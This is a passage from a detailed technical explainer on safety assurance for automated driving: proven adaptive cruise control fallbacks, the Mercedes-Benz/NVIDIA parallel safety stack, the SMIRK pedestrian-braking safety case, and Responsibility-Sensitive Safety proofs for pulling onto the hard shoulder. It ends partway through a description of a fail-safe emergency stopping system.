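Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s behind a van at 25 m/s. The van can brake at 10.5 m/s² and the car at 10 m/s², the car's braking builds up evenly over one second, and a step lasts 0.1 seconds. The van would stop in 30 m and the car in 63 m, so the gap must be at least 33 m. The MathWorks rule requires 52 m, so a proven ACC system does not have to keep an unusually long gap. On a wet road that halves both vehicles' braking, the minimum rises to 48 m, and a monitor that still assumed a dry road would act too late.

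The braking builds up gradually for comfort. In simulations that used the recorded movements of more than 300 vehicles on a Los Angeles freeway, with extra sudden stops added, acceleration changed far less abruptly with gradual braking than with immediate full braking, and the average gap was 24 m instead of 22 m. In a test with three of these cars in a line, the fallback was active 9 to 10% of the time. It intervened far more often than the Surrey cages because it always assumes the vehicle ahead may brake as hard as possible, and because the ordinary controller aims for exactly the minimum safe gap. Most interventions ended while the braking was still mild.

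In *Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control*, Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek extended the method to handle vehicles that cut in. A car that cuts in can make the gap unsafe through no fault of the car behind, so no controller can guarantee a safe gap at every moment. Their controller restores the gap within a set time, provided that the other car brakes no harder than 2 m/s². If a collision already looks unavoidable, the controller brakes fully. It therefore guarantees only that the car will not cause a collision.

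They used model predictive control as the ordinary controller but point out that the method can safeguard any other controller, "even neural networks". A manufacturer could then replace the network in an update without recertifying the car's safety. comma.ai makes a similar claim for openpilot, but its fallback is the human driver.

Thirty-one people tried the proven system and a conventional ACC system in a BMW driving simulator. In one scenario, a van ahead swerved aside and revealed a stationary vehicle. The participants rated their feeling of safety at 4.2 out of 5 with the proven system and 3.6 with the conventional one, and their comfort at 4.2 and 2.5. The proven system accounts for every relevant vehicle in the lane, not only the nearest one, and if its sensors can't cover part of the lane, it assumes that a stationary vehicle is there.

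When the car approached the end of a traffic jam at high speed, however, about three quarters of the participants wanted to intervene with either system, and they rated the braking as late. An attentive driver supervising the car may therefore overrule a correct system, because braking that is provably early enough can feel the same as braking that has failed.

### When the check uses the same distance

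In all of these designs, a complex, unverified controller does the normal driving, a monitor checks it, and a simpler fallback takes over if necessary. In the safety cages, the monitor and the fallback are one program. Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the fallback, but both need accurate positions for the other vehicles.

The Surrey cages calculate risk from the same distance and speeds that the network receives, which the simulator supplied without error. Magdici and Althoff do not consider sensor performance. Althoff and colleagues do account for measurement errors, by requiring the perception software to output a range that contains each vehicle's true position and speed. The monitor then calculates with the nearest position and the lowest speed in that range.

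A monitor can use an uncertainty estimate to work out how close the van might be. Althoff and colleagues suggest a range of four standard deviations on each side of the estimate. If the measured gap to the van is 40 m and the standard deviation is 1.6 m, as with the similar estimates in the table, the nearest position in that range is 33.5 m ahead. This is just above the 33 m minimum, so the car may continue. With the scattered estimates, that position is 19 m ahead, so the fallback brakes the car.

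But if the perception software outputs 60 m for a van that is 40 m away, with the same small standard deviation, the range does not contain the van. If the 20 m error persists as the car gets closer, the fallback takes over at a measured gap of about 39 m, when the van is really 19 m away. If the software misses the van entirely, the monitor has nothing to check. The rule about hidden parts of the lane does not help either, because it applies where the sensors have no view, and here they have a clear view of the van.

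A monitor with its own perception can catch such errors, as long as the two systems tend to fail in different situations. Suppose each system misses one stopped car in 100. If their misses are unrelated, they will both miss the same car one time in 10,000. If the monitor misses half of the cars that the main system misses, perhaps because they are unlit at night, this rises to one in 200. False alarms nearly double if either system can trigger the brakes and their false alarms rarely coincide. Deliberately disturbing the camera image can also mislead ACC networks, and emergency braking that works independently of the network reduces the harm.

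### Two parallel systems in production cars

Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA are bringing a design of this kind to ordinary cars with MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, a Level 2 system that follows a navigation route through city traffic. NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that its software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA would use an end-to-end network for the core driving and a "parallel classical safety stack" (a stack is a complete set of driving programs). The network belongs to the Alpamayo family of models, and the safety system is called Halos.

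NVIDIA's (2025) diagram of Halos shows an end-to-end network next to a modular stack with separate perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails send the car's controls either the network's validated plan or a fallback plan. The overall structure matches the Munich design, but NVIDIA has not published a comparable proof or the exact conditions for switching between the plans.

Descriptions of those conditions differ. In TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that a "policy and safety evaluator" switches to the simpler system if confidence is low. Hogan, in *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro*, describes a layer of fixed rules around the network, such as stopping at a stop sign, and contrasts it with Tesla's system, which has no such rules. A switch that depends on confidence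 will miss errors like the one in the motorcycle's distance, where every estimate is wrong but the uncertainty is low. A fixed rule can catch such an error if its information about the road is correct. The car may use both methods.

In another post, NVIDIA states that the two stacks provide redundancy in sensing as well as in planning and execution. According to SelfDrivingCars360, the guardrail layer has its own perception and automatic emergency braking, and its functions are "deterministic" and rule-based. That would be an advantage over the experiments above. But the second stack may also contain neural networks, since recognising a vehicle in a camera image normally takes one, and a trained network is also deterministic in the sense that the same image always produces the same output. Whether any such networks use the same cameras as Alpamayo, or learned from the same recordings, is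 not public.

The companies have also not published how often the fallback takes over, how often it does so needlessly or how many errors it misses. NVIDIA's figures, such as seven million lines of safety-assessed code and two million integration tests a day, measure development and testing effort. Market Business News' *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* notes that the partners' announcement in October 2026 contained no independent safety results.

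Customers have barely started to use the system. In January NVIDIA expected it to reach US roads in 2026, but Hogan reports that American sales will begin in spring 2027, after a test phase with owners in California. Germany's vehicle authority approved it in November 2026 (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*). Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich can try it from December, and the German launch is due in the first half of 2027.

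A journalist who tested the system in San Francisco had to intervene twice within an hour, according to Jalopnik's *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*. The car pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a stopped bus without enough room to merge back ahead of it. Later it detected a stop sign that did not exist and stopped in the middle of the street. It is not known which stack made either mistake. The second mistake shows how a fixed rule can fail, because a rule to stop at every stop sign also makes the car stop at a falsely detected one.

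The driver solved that problem by tapping the accelerator. NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz plan to use the same two stacks in an S-Class robotaxi, with lidar (a laser distance sensor) and redundant computers, according to IT-Online's *At 140 years old, Mercedes-Benz unveils Nvidia-powered S-Class* (2026). Without a driver to correct a needless stop, the software would have to recognise that the sign was not there.

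## SMIRK: a published safety case for an emergency-braking network

A Swedish research team developed SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its source code, 185 GB of images and a complete safety case for the part that contains neural networks. Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA have not published the full safety argument for their two stacks, which are much larger than SMIRK. SMIRK comes from the third project in the SMILE series, whose first workshops favoured a safety cage. The team stresses that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real car.

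### From radar to brakes

SMIRK contains two neural networks, connected by ordinary code written in Python:

1. The radar detects an object, and the code calculates the time to collision. If this is below four seconds, the next step follows.
2. The latest camera image goes to the first network, the pedestrian detector. It draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian and gives each box a confidence score. A score of at least 0.448 counts as a detection.
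3. The second network, the supervisor, checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images.
4. Hand-written rules check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, the code applies full braking.

The detector is YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf design with 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters, about 4,000 times as many as in the ACC controller that Tran and colleagues analysed. The SMIRK team considered formal proof too immature for a network of this size, so they relied on testing.

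Each check after the radar can prevent false braking, but it can also block braking that is needed. None of them can add braking, which is all the Surrey safety cages can do. The team based this design on a hazard analysis, which rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. It rated needless emergency braking, or "ghost braking", as severe and almost uncontrollable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. SMIRK's driver steers and controls the speed, so relying on that driver's attention is more reasonable than it was in the hands-free Fords.

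The supervisor is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into far fewer numbers (here 1,024) and then rebuild it. It rebuilds an image well only if the image resembles its training data, so SMIRK measures the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt images and rejects the original if this exceeds 0.004.

When the autoencoder received the whole camera image, the difference between the image and its reconstruction rose clearly at nightfall or in heavy fog, but hardly changed when a strange object was on the road. SMIRK therefore gives the autoencoder only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a fixed shape. SMIRK skips this check at distances under 10 m, where it was too unreliable. Beyond 10 m, SMIRK ignores an object for the rest of the approach after a single rejection.

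### A road with one pedestrian

The operational design domain is a clearly marked single-lane country road through open green fields. The weather is clear and the sun is overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The simulator offers eight human figures and five basic shapes, which stand for everything else that might be on the road. The team divided them among three sets of images. The training images showed a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes, a businessman and a cylinder. The developers' own tests used two other adults, a sphere and a cone. The final verification used a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid.

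### How AMLAS builds the argument

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS divides the work into six stages and prescribes 34 documents and data sets. Each stage produces an argument, consisting of a claim and the evidence for it, and the six arguments together form the safety case for the network. The team built this safety case within the process of ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction.

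| Stage | Claim for SMIRK | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain | System description, description of the domain, hazard analysis |
| 2. Requirements | The detailed requirements correctly express what the whole system must do | Formal inspection by reviewers from the partner organisations |
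| 3. Data | The images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Inspection of the data specification, code reviews, automated checks |
| 4. Training | The team chose a suitable network and trained it appropriately | Development log, tests on 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | The network meets the requirements on images that played no part in its development | Tests by separate engineers on 208,884 images |
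| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold when the network runs inside SMIRK | Simulated drives, a log of known errors, the safety cage |

The first stage assumes that the hazard analysis assigned the right requirements to the component. AMLAS leaves checking this assumption to the safety work on the whole vehicle, so an error there would pass through all six stages.

### One branch from claim to test result

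The branch about missed pedestrians runs as follows:

1. **Top claim.** Within the operational design domain, the pedestrian recognition component meets the safety requirements assigned to it.
2. **System requirement.** SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. **Component requirement.** To satisfy the "if", the component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision is below four seconds.
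4. **Numerical requirement.** Among other things, it must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.
5. **Verification claim.** The component stays within this limit on the verification images. Supporting claims state that these images are sufficient, that the test platform is representative and that the testers were independent of the developers.
6. **Test result.** Of 92,592 images in this range, the component missed the pedestrian in 2,927, or 3.2%.

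The safety case is weakest where it connects "all valid scenarios" to a 7% miss rate, because the rate does not show how the misses are distributed. If misses in successive images were independent, five in a row would occur less than twice in a million sequences. But if the component missed every pedestrian of one kind and no others, 7% of pedestrians would get no braking at all.

Borg and colleagues adapted their requirements from earlier research on pedestrian detection and did not calculate the limit from an acceptable level of harm. The matching requirement for 93% accuracy within 80 m comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team then checked in trials that it suited SMIRK.

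### Results, and what the supervisor costs

These are the results on the verification images. The limits are those in the published requirements:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
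| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also met its other two numerical requirements. It had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It had to process at least ten images per second, and the slowest image took 0.052 seconds.

The first row understates SMIRK's performance because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. With the supervisor, SMIRK detected the pedestrian in 98% of the images that contained one. A detection counts as false if its box overlaps too little with the true one, so some "false detections" are of children who are in the image but whose boxes are badly placed.

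The team concludes that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row contradicts this. The published requirement is that 99% of sequences contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail. The results table applies a limit of 3% instead. Under the published 1% limit, the detector passes on its own but fails with the supervisor.

Without the supervisor, SMIRK exceeds the limit on false detections. The supervisor rejected every cube and pyramid and reduced false detections within 80 m from 330 to 23, but it also raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972.

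Nearly all the additional misses were of the construction worker. The detector alone missed him in 54 images, and adding the supervisor raised this to 2,600. For the businesswoman, the number rose only from 74 to 87. The worker's appearance apparently differed too much from the three people in the training images. All the additional misses were within 50 m, where each figure appears in about 29,000 images, so SMIRK missed the worker in about 9% of those images. This exceeds the 7% limit, which SMIRK meets only on average. A separate requirement is that the component identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

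The developers' own tests, which used other pedestrian figures, did not reveal this problem. In them, the supervisor raised the number of misses within 50 m only from 173 to 193. The evidence came from independent verification on new figures, as AMLAS prescribes. But the team identifies children as the most difficult group in its discussion and does not include the worker in its log of known errors.

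A rejection is final, so if the supervisor wrongly rejects the worker in the first image after the radar alarm, SMIRK will not brake for him at all. At speeds below 45 km/h, that first image comes when he is less than 50 m away, the range in which the supervisor often rejected him.

### Braking in the simulator

For the final tests, the team combined features such as the pedestrian's appearance, speed and direction and the car's speed into 2,430 possible scenarios. They selected 25 that include every pairing of two features at least once. In another 13 scenarios, a basic shape replaced the pedestrian. The team then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

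SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. Four of the 25 scenarios involved the construction worker, and SMIRK passed all eight of those tests, including repeats. These tests provide little evidence about the problem above, because a system that failed to brake for him 9% of the time would still pass all eight almost half the time.

In two of the first 25 drives, the car hit the pedestrian, but both count as passes because the test only required SMIRK to start braking. In one, the pedestrian was 15 m ahead, which left too little room to stop, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s. The second result is hard to explain by lack of room alone, because braking at 8 m/s² would have reduced the speed to about 11 m/s even after a half-second delay.

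The opposite problem is that SMIRK brakes early. At 70 km/h, a time to collision of four seconds corresponds to 78 m, but an emergency stop with the same half-second delay takes only about 33 m. In ten of the 25 drives, the car stayed at least 25 m from the pedestrian. Many drivers would only be about to brake gently at 78 m, so on a real road some of these full stops would count as ghost braking. The tests cannot reveal this because every pedestrian scenario would have ended in a collision without SMIRK, so none included a pedestrian who would have cleared the road in time.

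### How well supervisors recognise the unfamiliar

Several members of the SMIRK team had already studied supervisors more generally. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) propose testing supervisors with seven measures, because relying on one can be misleading. The most common measure is AUROC, the probability that a supervisor gives a random unfamiliar image a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect supervisor and 0.5 for one that guesses.

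An autoencoder trained on simulated motorways in sunshine scored 1 on both foggy motorways and city streets. A simpler supervisor, which used an image classifier's own confidence, scored 0.857 on small photographs of objects and animals, but with a threshold that rejected 5% of the familiar photographs, it caught only 28% of the unfamiliar ones. Henriksson and colleagues also describe a "catch-22" in which it is unclear whether using one network to supervise another improves safety. In the case of SMIRK's construction worker, the second network made one kind of error much more common.

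Supervisors can also reject many images they should accept. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) compared three supervisors on four image classifiers. With thresholds that caught 95% of unfamiliar photographs, the supervisors also rejected 46% to 72% of familiar ones. The task was particularly hard because some kinds of object appeared in both the familiar and unfamiliar sets.

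Random noise should be easier to recognise, and a supervisor called ODIN scored 0.998 on it with one classifier. With another, it scored 0.055, meaning it nearly always rated noise as more familiar than real photographs. A supervisor's score could differ by 0.1 to 0.2 even between versions of a classifier with almost identical accuracy. Developers would therefore have to retest such a supervisor after every update to the network.

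These experiments used small images, most of them unrelated to driving. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) used three networks that label each pixel of a real street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All three were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of images from mainly German cities. The supervisor discarded labels whose network output looked unusual. One example of a safety requirement was an error of at most 15% while keeping labels for at least half the pixels.

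On new Cityscapes images, all three networks met both targets and kept at least 98% of the pixels. On images from Karlsruhe, also in Germany, they kept between 46% and 98%. On Audi's images from south-eastern Germany, the best network kept 43% and the others less than 1%. On American and Israeli images, all three kept less than 1%. These are best-case figures, because the researchers adjusted the thresholds to each image, which would not be feasible in a moving car. The collections also differ in camera position and labelling, so location is not the only cause of the drop.

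A supervisor that rejects nearly all of a network's predictions has detected that the network is unreliable in the current conditions, but the car still has to respond to them. Henriksson and colleagues note that rejecting a prediction does not remove the risk, and that the vehicle should proceed with caution. SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver, but a highly automated vehicle does not have that option.

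### How far the argument reaches

Borg and colleagues see the lack of variety in the images without pedestrians as a particular weakness. Real roads are full of signs, animals, bins and shadows, but the simulator contains only what someone has added, and its background hardly changes apart from moving clouds.

The proportions are also unrealistic, since about 97% of the verification images contain a pedestrian, while harmless objects are far more common on a real road. Without the supervisor, roughly half of the 330 false detections were pyramids. That is only about 0.1% of all the images within 80 m, but nearly 3% of those without a pedestrian. The supervisor removed these errors, but nobody has tested it on objects a real camera would record.

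The radar simulation is also crude. All human figures return the same radar signal, and all the shapes return another, simpler one. The team acknowledges that more realistic signals might have changed the results of the simulated drives. It expects SMIRK's requirements to carry over to real vehicles, but says the work on data and deployment would change the most.

The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might make them liable, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what to the safety case. The team accepts that this weakens the validity of the work.

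The safety case reasonably supports the claim that SMIRK usually brakes for simulated pedestrians on one kind of road. It does not establish how many real pedestrians such a system would save or endanger. The team published its results for each type of pedestrian, so outsiders can find the problem with the construction worker and the discrepancy between the 1% and 3% limits. Outsiders cannot check Ford's or Tesla's emergency braking in this way.

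### The US deadline for emergency braking

The US standard that will require new cars to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph also covers pedestrians. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets a deadline of 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed delaying both deadlines by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The public can still comment, and the 2029 deadline applies until the agency adopts the change, although its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, sounds final.

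NHTSA argues that the technology has progressed less than expected. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, emergency braking had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In a notice quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency warns that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles. Carmakers had already asked a court to overturn the rule, calling its 62 mph requirement unrealistic (Claims Journal, 2025). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

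The standard requires emergency braking for pedestrians to work at up to 45 mph, close to SMIRK's maximum of 70 km/h (43 mph). But SMIRK's domain excludes low light, one of the conditions in which current cars perform poorly. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and its risks. SMIRK's designers added a supervisor because of this hazard.

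## Proving that a car can reach the hard shoulder

While an emergency-braking system like SMIRK only has to slow the car in time, a car that pulls over has to cross lanes that other vehicles are using and stop at a chosen point on the shoulder without hitting anyone. Researchers in Japan have proved that a car can do this under stated conditions. Their proof extends a set of driving rules that Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance technology, published in 2017.

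### A formula for the following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls these rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It argues that road testing cannot show that a car meets its safety target of at most one death per billion hours of driving. At an average of 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and testers would have to start again after any change to the planning software. If engineers instead prove that certain rules prevent crashes, the proof remains valid when the software changes, as long as the car still follows the rules.

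No car can avoid every crash, because another vehicle on a busy motorway can always swerve into it. RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes one. Its rules require the car not to hit the vehicle ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. The car must also take care where its view is limited, and avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another.

For the vehicle ahead, RSS turns the rule into a minimum distance:

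safe distance = speed × delay + ½ × acceleration × delay² + (speed + acceleration × delay)² / (2 × own braking) − (lead car's speed)² / (2 × lead car's braking)

The formula describes a worst case. The lead car brakes at the maximum rate assumed in the rules. The following car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only at the guaranteed minimum rate.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s. The following car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². During the response time, the follower covers 12.75 m and reaches 26 m/s. It then needs 84.5 m to stop. The lead car stops in 39 m, so the safe distance is about 58 m.

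The MathWorks rule gives 45 m at this speed. The RSS distance depends heavily on the assumed values. If the follower guarantees 6 m/s² of braking instead of 4, the distance falls to 30 m. If the lead car might brake at 10 m/s², it rises to 66 m. Allowing for unlimited braking would mean treating every lead car as stationary and leaving 97 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally, and they want regulators to set the values. The proof does not cover a lead car that brakes harder than the chosen value.

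An RSS rule also prescribes a "proper response" when the gap becomes too small. During its response time, the car may accelerate no harder than assumed. It must then brake at the guaranteed rate or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that in the worst case, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so a car that starts with a safe gap cannot hit the car ahead. Each such episode begins with a safe gap and ends with a safe gap or a standstill, so the argument holds for any number of episodes.

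*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, stresses that a rule reduces future safety to a condition the car can check now. Teuber and colleagues' invariant for ACC does the same but assumes that the lead car keeps a constant speed, whereas the RSS distance allows the lead car to brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the RSS rule for cars in a single lane. The proof was built with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, the logic that Teuber and colleagues also use.

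### Why a careful car can miss the shoulder

In the pull-over problem, the automated car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle, and two more vehicles are in lane 2. The car must stop at a set point in lane 3, which is the shoulder.

A car can avoid collisions and still fail to reach the hard shoulder. If traffic in lane 2 moves at 20 m/s, the safe distance with the values above is 40 m. A car that changes into this lane is responsible for keeping that distance from both the vehicle ahead and the vehicle behind, so it needs an opening of about 85 m, including its own length. But vehicles that follow each other with a two-second time gap leave only 40 m. The car can therefore keep yielding until it has passed the stopping point, without breaking an RSS rule.

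In simulations of the problem, a car that followed only the collision-avoiding rules reached the stopping point while still in its original lane. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) models the same scenario with another formal method and also treats the original rules as necessary but not sufficient.

Accelerating towards an opening further ahead may help, but it brings the car closer to the vehicle in front, and the car may then be going too fast to stop at the chosen point. A rule that guarantees arrival has to account for all of this before the car starts the manoeuvre.

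### Working backwards from the stopping point

Researchers at Japan's National Institute of Informatics and partner institutions extended RSS to include arrival, and call the result goal-aware RSS. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, summarise the method and build on it. Each claim in the proof has four parts:

- a precondition, which is true when the manoeuvre starts
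- a program, which describes what the car does
- a goal, which is true when the program ends
- a safety condition, which is true at every moment in between

The claim also states that the program finishes. Many proofs about software show only that the goal is true if the program finishes. A car that yields forever never finishes, so it would satisfy that weaker claim without reaching the shoulder.

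The proof divides the manoeuvre into four stages and works backwards from the last. Each stage needs a precondition that guarantees both its own goal and the precondition of the next stage. In an example with invented numbers, the car travels at 25 m/s, traffic in lane 2 moves at 20 m/s, each lane change takes four seconds and the car brakes at 4 m/s².

| Stage | Goal of the stage | Road used | Latest start, before the stopping point |
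|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare in lane 1 | Beside a large enough opening, at the speed of lane 2 | 28 m | 238 m |
| 2. Change to lane 2 | Fully in lane 2 | 80 m | 210 m |
| 3. Change to the shoulder | Fully on the shoulder | 80 m | 130 m |
| 4. Brake | At rest at the chosen point | 50 m | 50 m |

The car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it has to be on the shoulder at least 50 m before the chosen stopping point. It has to leave lane 2 at least 130 m before that point, and the earlier steps are worked out the same way, back to the start. If the car needs another five seconds in lane 1 to line up with an opening, the total distance rises from 238 m to 338 m.

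The actual preconditions are inequalities in the positions and speeds of all four vehicles. The car can either match the speed of the leading vehicle in lane 2 and merge between that vehicle and the one behind it, or slow to the legal minimum speed and merge behind both. Each manoeuvre has its own precondition, and the car may start if either precondition is true.

In the original derivation, the algebra program Mathematica solved the inequalities, but the researchers applied the rules of the logic by hand. They also simplified the model by treating a car that is changing lanes as occupying both lanes completely, so they could ignore its exact sideways position. They consider this reasonable for motorways without heavy traffic.

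### When another driver brakes

The guarantee of arrival depends on the other three vehicles holding their speed throughout the manoeuvre. The manoeuvre takes about 14 seconds in the example above, and one of those vehicles could well brake or accelerate in that time.

Eberhart and colleagues therefore add a second fallback to the usual monitor-and-fallback design. An ordinary planner drives the car while the precondition for reaching the shoulder holds with some margin. When the margin is nearly used up, a controller based on goal-aware RSS takes over and pulls the car over. If another vehicle changes speed, or a safe distance is about to be lost, a third program takes over and brakes according to the original RSS rule.

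This arrangement has two proven guarantees. If the other vehicles hold their speed, the car keeps its safe distances and stops at the chosen point. If any of them changes speed, the car still keeps a safe distance from every vehicle ahead, but it may not reach the shoulder. The second guarantee holds only if the vehicles behind keep their own safe distance, since a car that brakes in its lane cannot prevent others from running into it.

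The second guarantee does not specify where the car ends up, so a car that stops in a live lane satisfies it. Bryant Walker Smith associates Level 4 with a promise to leave the traffic lane. The proof does not support that promise on a busy motorway, because a single driver braking, even lightly, suspends the guarantee that the car will reach the hard shoulder.

The monitor's condition for continuing the pull-over is stricter still, because it requires all three vehicles to have zero acceleration. No real sensor would measure exactly zero for long. A practical system would need to tolerate small changes in speed, and the proof would have to cover them too.

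The controllers can also hand control back when conditions improve, so the car could yield for ever while the system switches back and forth. Eberhart and colleagues require a larger margin for switching back than for switching away. They also show that limiting the number of switches or adding a timer forces the process to end. For the complete three-layer system, however, they make only the weaker claim that the car is at the chosen point if the manoeuvre finishes.

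In their simulations, the car never crashed, and it reached the stopping point in every setting where the other vehicles did not brake. They describe two runs in which another vehicle braked. The car started at 14 m/s in lane 1, and the others drove at 10 m/s. In the first run, the stopping point was 180 m away. The car was accelerating towards the opening in lane 2 when the lead vehicle in that lane braked briefly. The collision-avoiding controller slowed the car, then handed control back, and the car merged into the same opening and reached the shoulder.

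In the second run, the stopping point was only 120 m away and the vehicle braked for two seconds at 3 m/s². By then the car could no longer merge safely into the opening. The goal-aware controller chose the other version of the manoeuvre, and the car slowed, merged behind both vehicles and again stopped at the intended point.

These runs show that the system can recover after the constant-speed assumption fails. But Eberhart and colleagues selected them as notable examples and do not report how often the car missed the shoulder when other vehicles braked.

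### Where a neural network fits in

The planner that drove the simulated car was a research prototype from Mazda that contained no neural network. It generates many short candidate paths and picks the one with the best score. As in the Munich design, a neural network could replace the planner without affecting the proof.

But like the ACC proofs, this one holds only if the positions and speeds it is given are correct, and these may come from a neural network. Pulling over requires more of these estimates than ACC does, including the speed of vehicles approaching from behind in the next lane. Suppose the car is about to merge at 20 m/s, and the perception software outputs 20 m/s for a vehicle behind that is actually travelling at 30 m/s. The monitor would let the car cut in 40 m ahead of that vehicle, although the RSS formula requires 110 m at the true speed.

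Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately from planning. They propose that at least two independent sensing systems detect every object. If the systems fail independently, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving can replace the billion hours of road tests otherwise needed.

In *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021) tested a neural network as the untrusted planner, though at intersections rather than on the way to a shoulder. Parked vehicles and other obstacles hide part of the crossing traffic. The network takes in distances and speeds, including those of imaginary vehicles at the edge of the visible area, and outputs a command to raise, lower or maintain the car's acceleration.

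Before the car carries out a command, ordinary code calculates where the vehicles would be at the next decision in the worst case. In that case, a hidden vehicle arrives at the maximum speed, a visible one accelerates towards the crossing point, and the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop. The code accepts the command only if the car could then still stop before the crossing point or clear it in time. Otherwise, an emergency action replaces the command.

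The network learned by trial and error in simulation, with a penalty for every command the check rejected. It predicts the whole range of possible outcomes of each command, not only the average, so the car can drive more cautiously when uncertainty is high. It crossed eight seconds faster on average than a network trained in the usual way. It needed 83% fewer interventions than a hand-written policy that always took the fastest permitted action, and was only slightly slower.

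No policy caused a collision in training or evaluation. The check allows for errors of up to three standard deviations in the measured distances and speeds, and the simulated errors never exceeded that limit. The experiment therefore did not test larger errors, or a visible vehicle that the perception software fails to detect.

### Choosing where to stop

Kamran and colleagues' car always stops short of the crossing point, and Eberhart and colleagues set the position on the shoulder in advance, so a network does not choose the stopping place in either experiment.

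A learned component could make this choice, for example by finding stretches of shoulder in the camera image and ranking them. The goal-aware precondition would be a useful check on its proposals. In the example above, a place 150 m ahead would fail the check because the car needs 238 m, but one 400 m ahead might pass.

But the precondition covers only whether the car can reach the hard shoulder. It does not check whether the "shoulder" is really a slip road or whether a broken-down lorry is standing on it. The model places all vehicles in lanes 1 and 2, so the proof assumes an empty shoulder. If the network misses the lorry, the car can meet every condition in the proof and still hit it. A safety case for the whole manoeuvre would need separate evidence that the network recognises free shoulders, which would have to come from tests, as it did for SMIRK's pedestrian detector.

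The proof also assumes that the car should pull over, which was the wrong decision in the Cruise crash of October 2023. It ends once the car has stopped. Kröger and Brettin found that regulations and standards contain almost no detail on how a car should leave the shoulder, or on who should remove it if the fault remains.

### Stopping after the electronics have failed

Goal-aware RSS needs working sensors, computers and steering throughout the manoeuvre. A lightning strike or an electromagnetic attack could disable all of them at once, including the backups. *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, presents a system for this case that a team mainly from research institutes in Karlsruhe built and tested.

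The simplest response to a total failure is to brake fully, but this can cause a rear-end collision or a skid, or leave the car on a railway crossing. The Karlsruhe system therefore decides how hard to brake before anything has failed:

1. While the electronics work, a planner repeatedly calculates the best braking strength in case they fail within the next fraction of a second.
2. It sets a hydraulic valve to that strength. The car does not brake yet.
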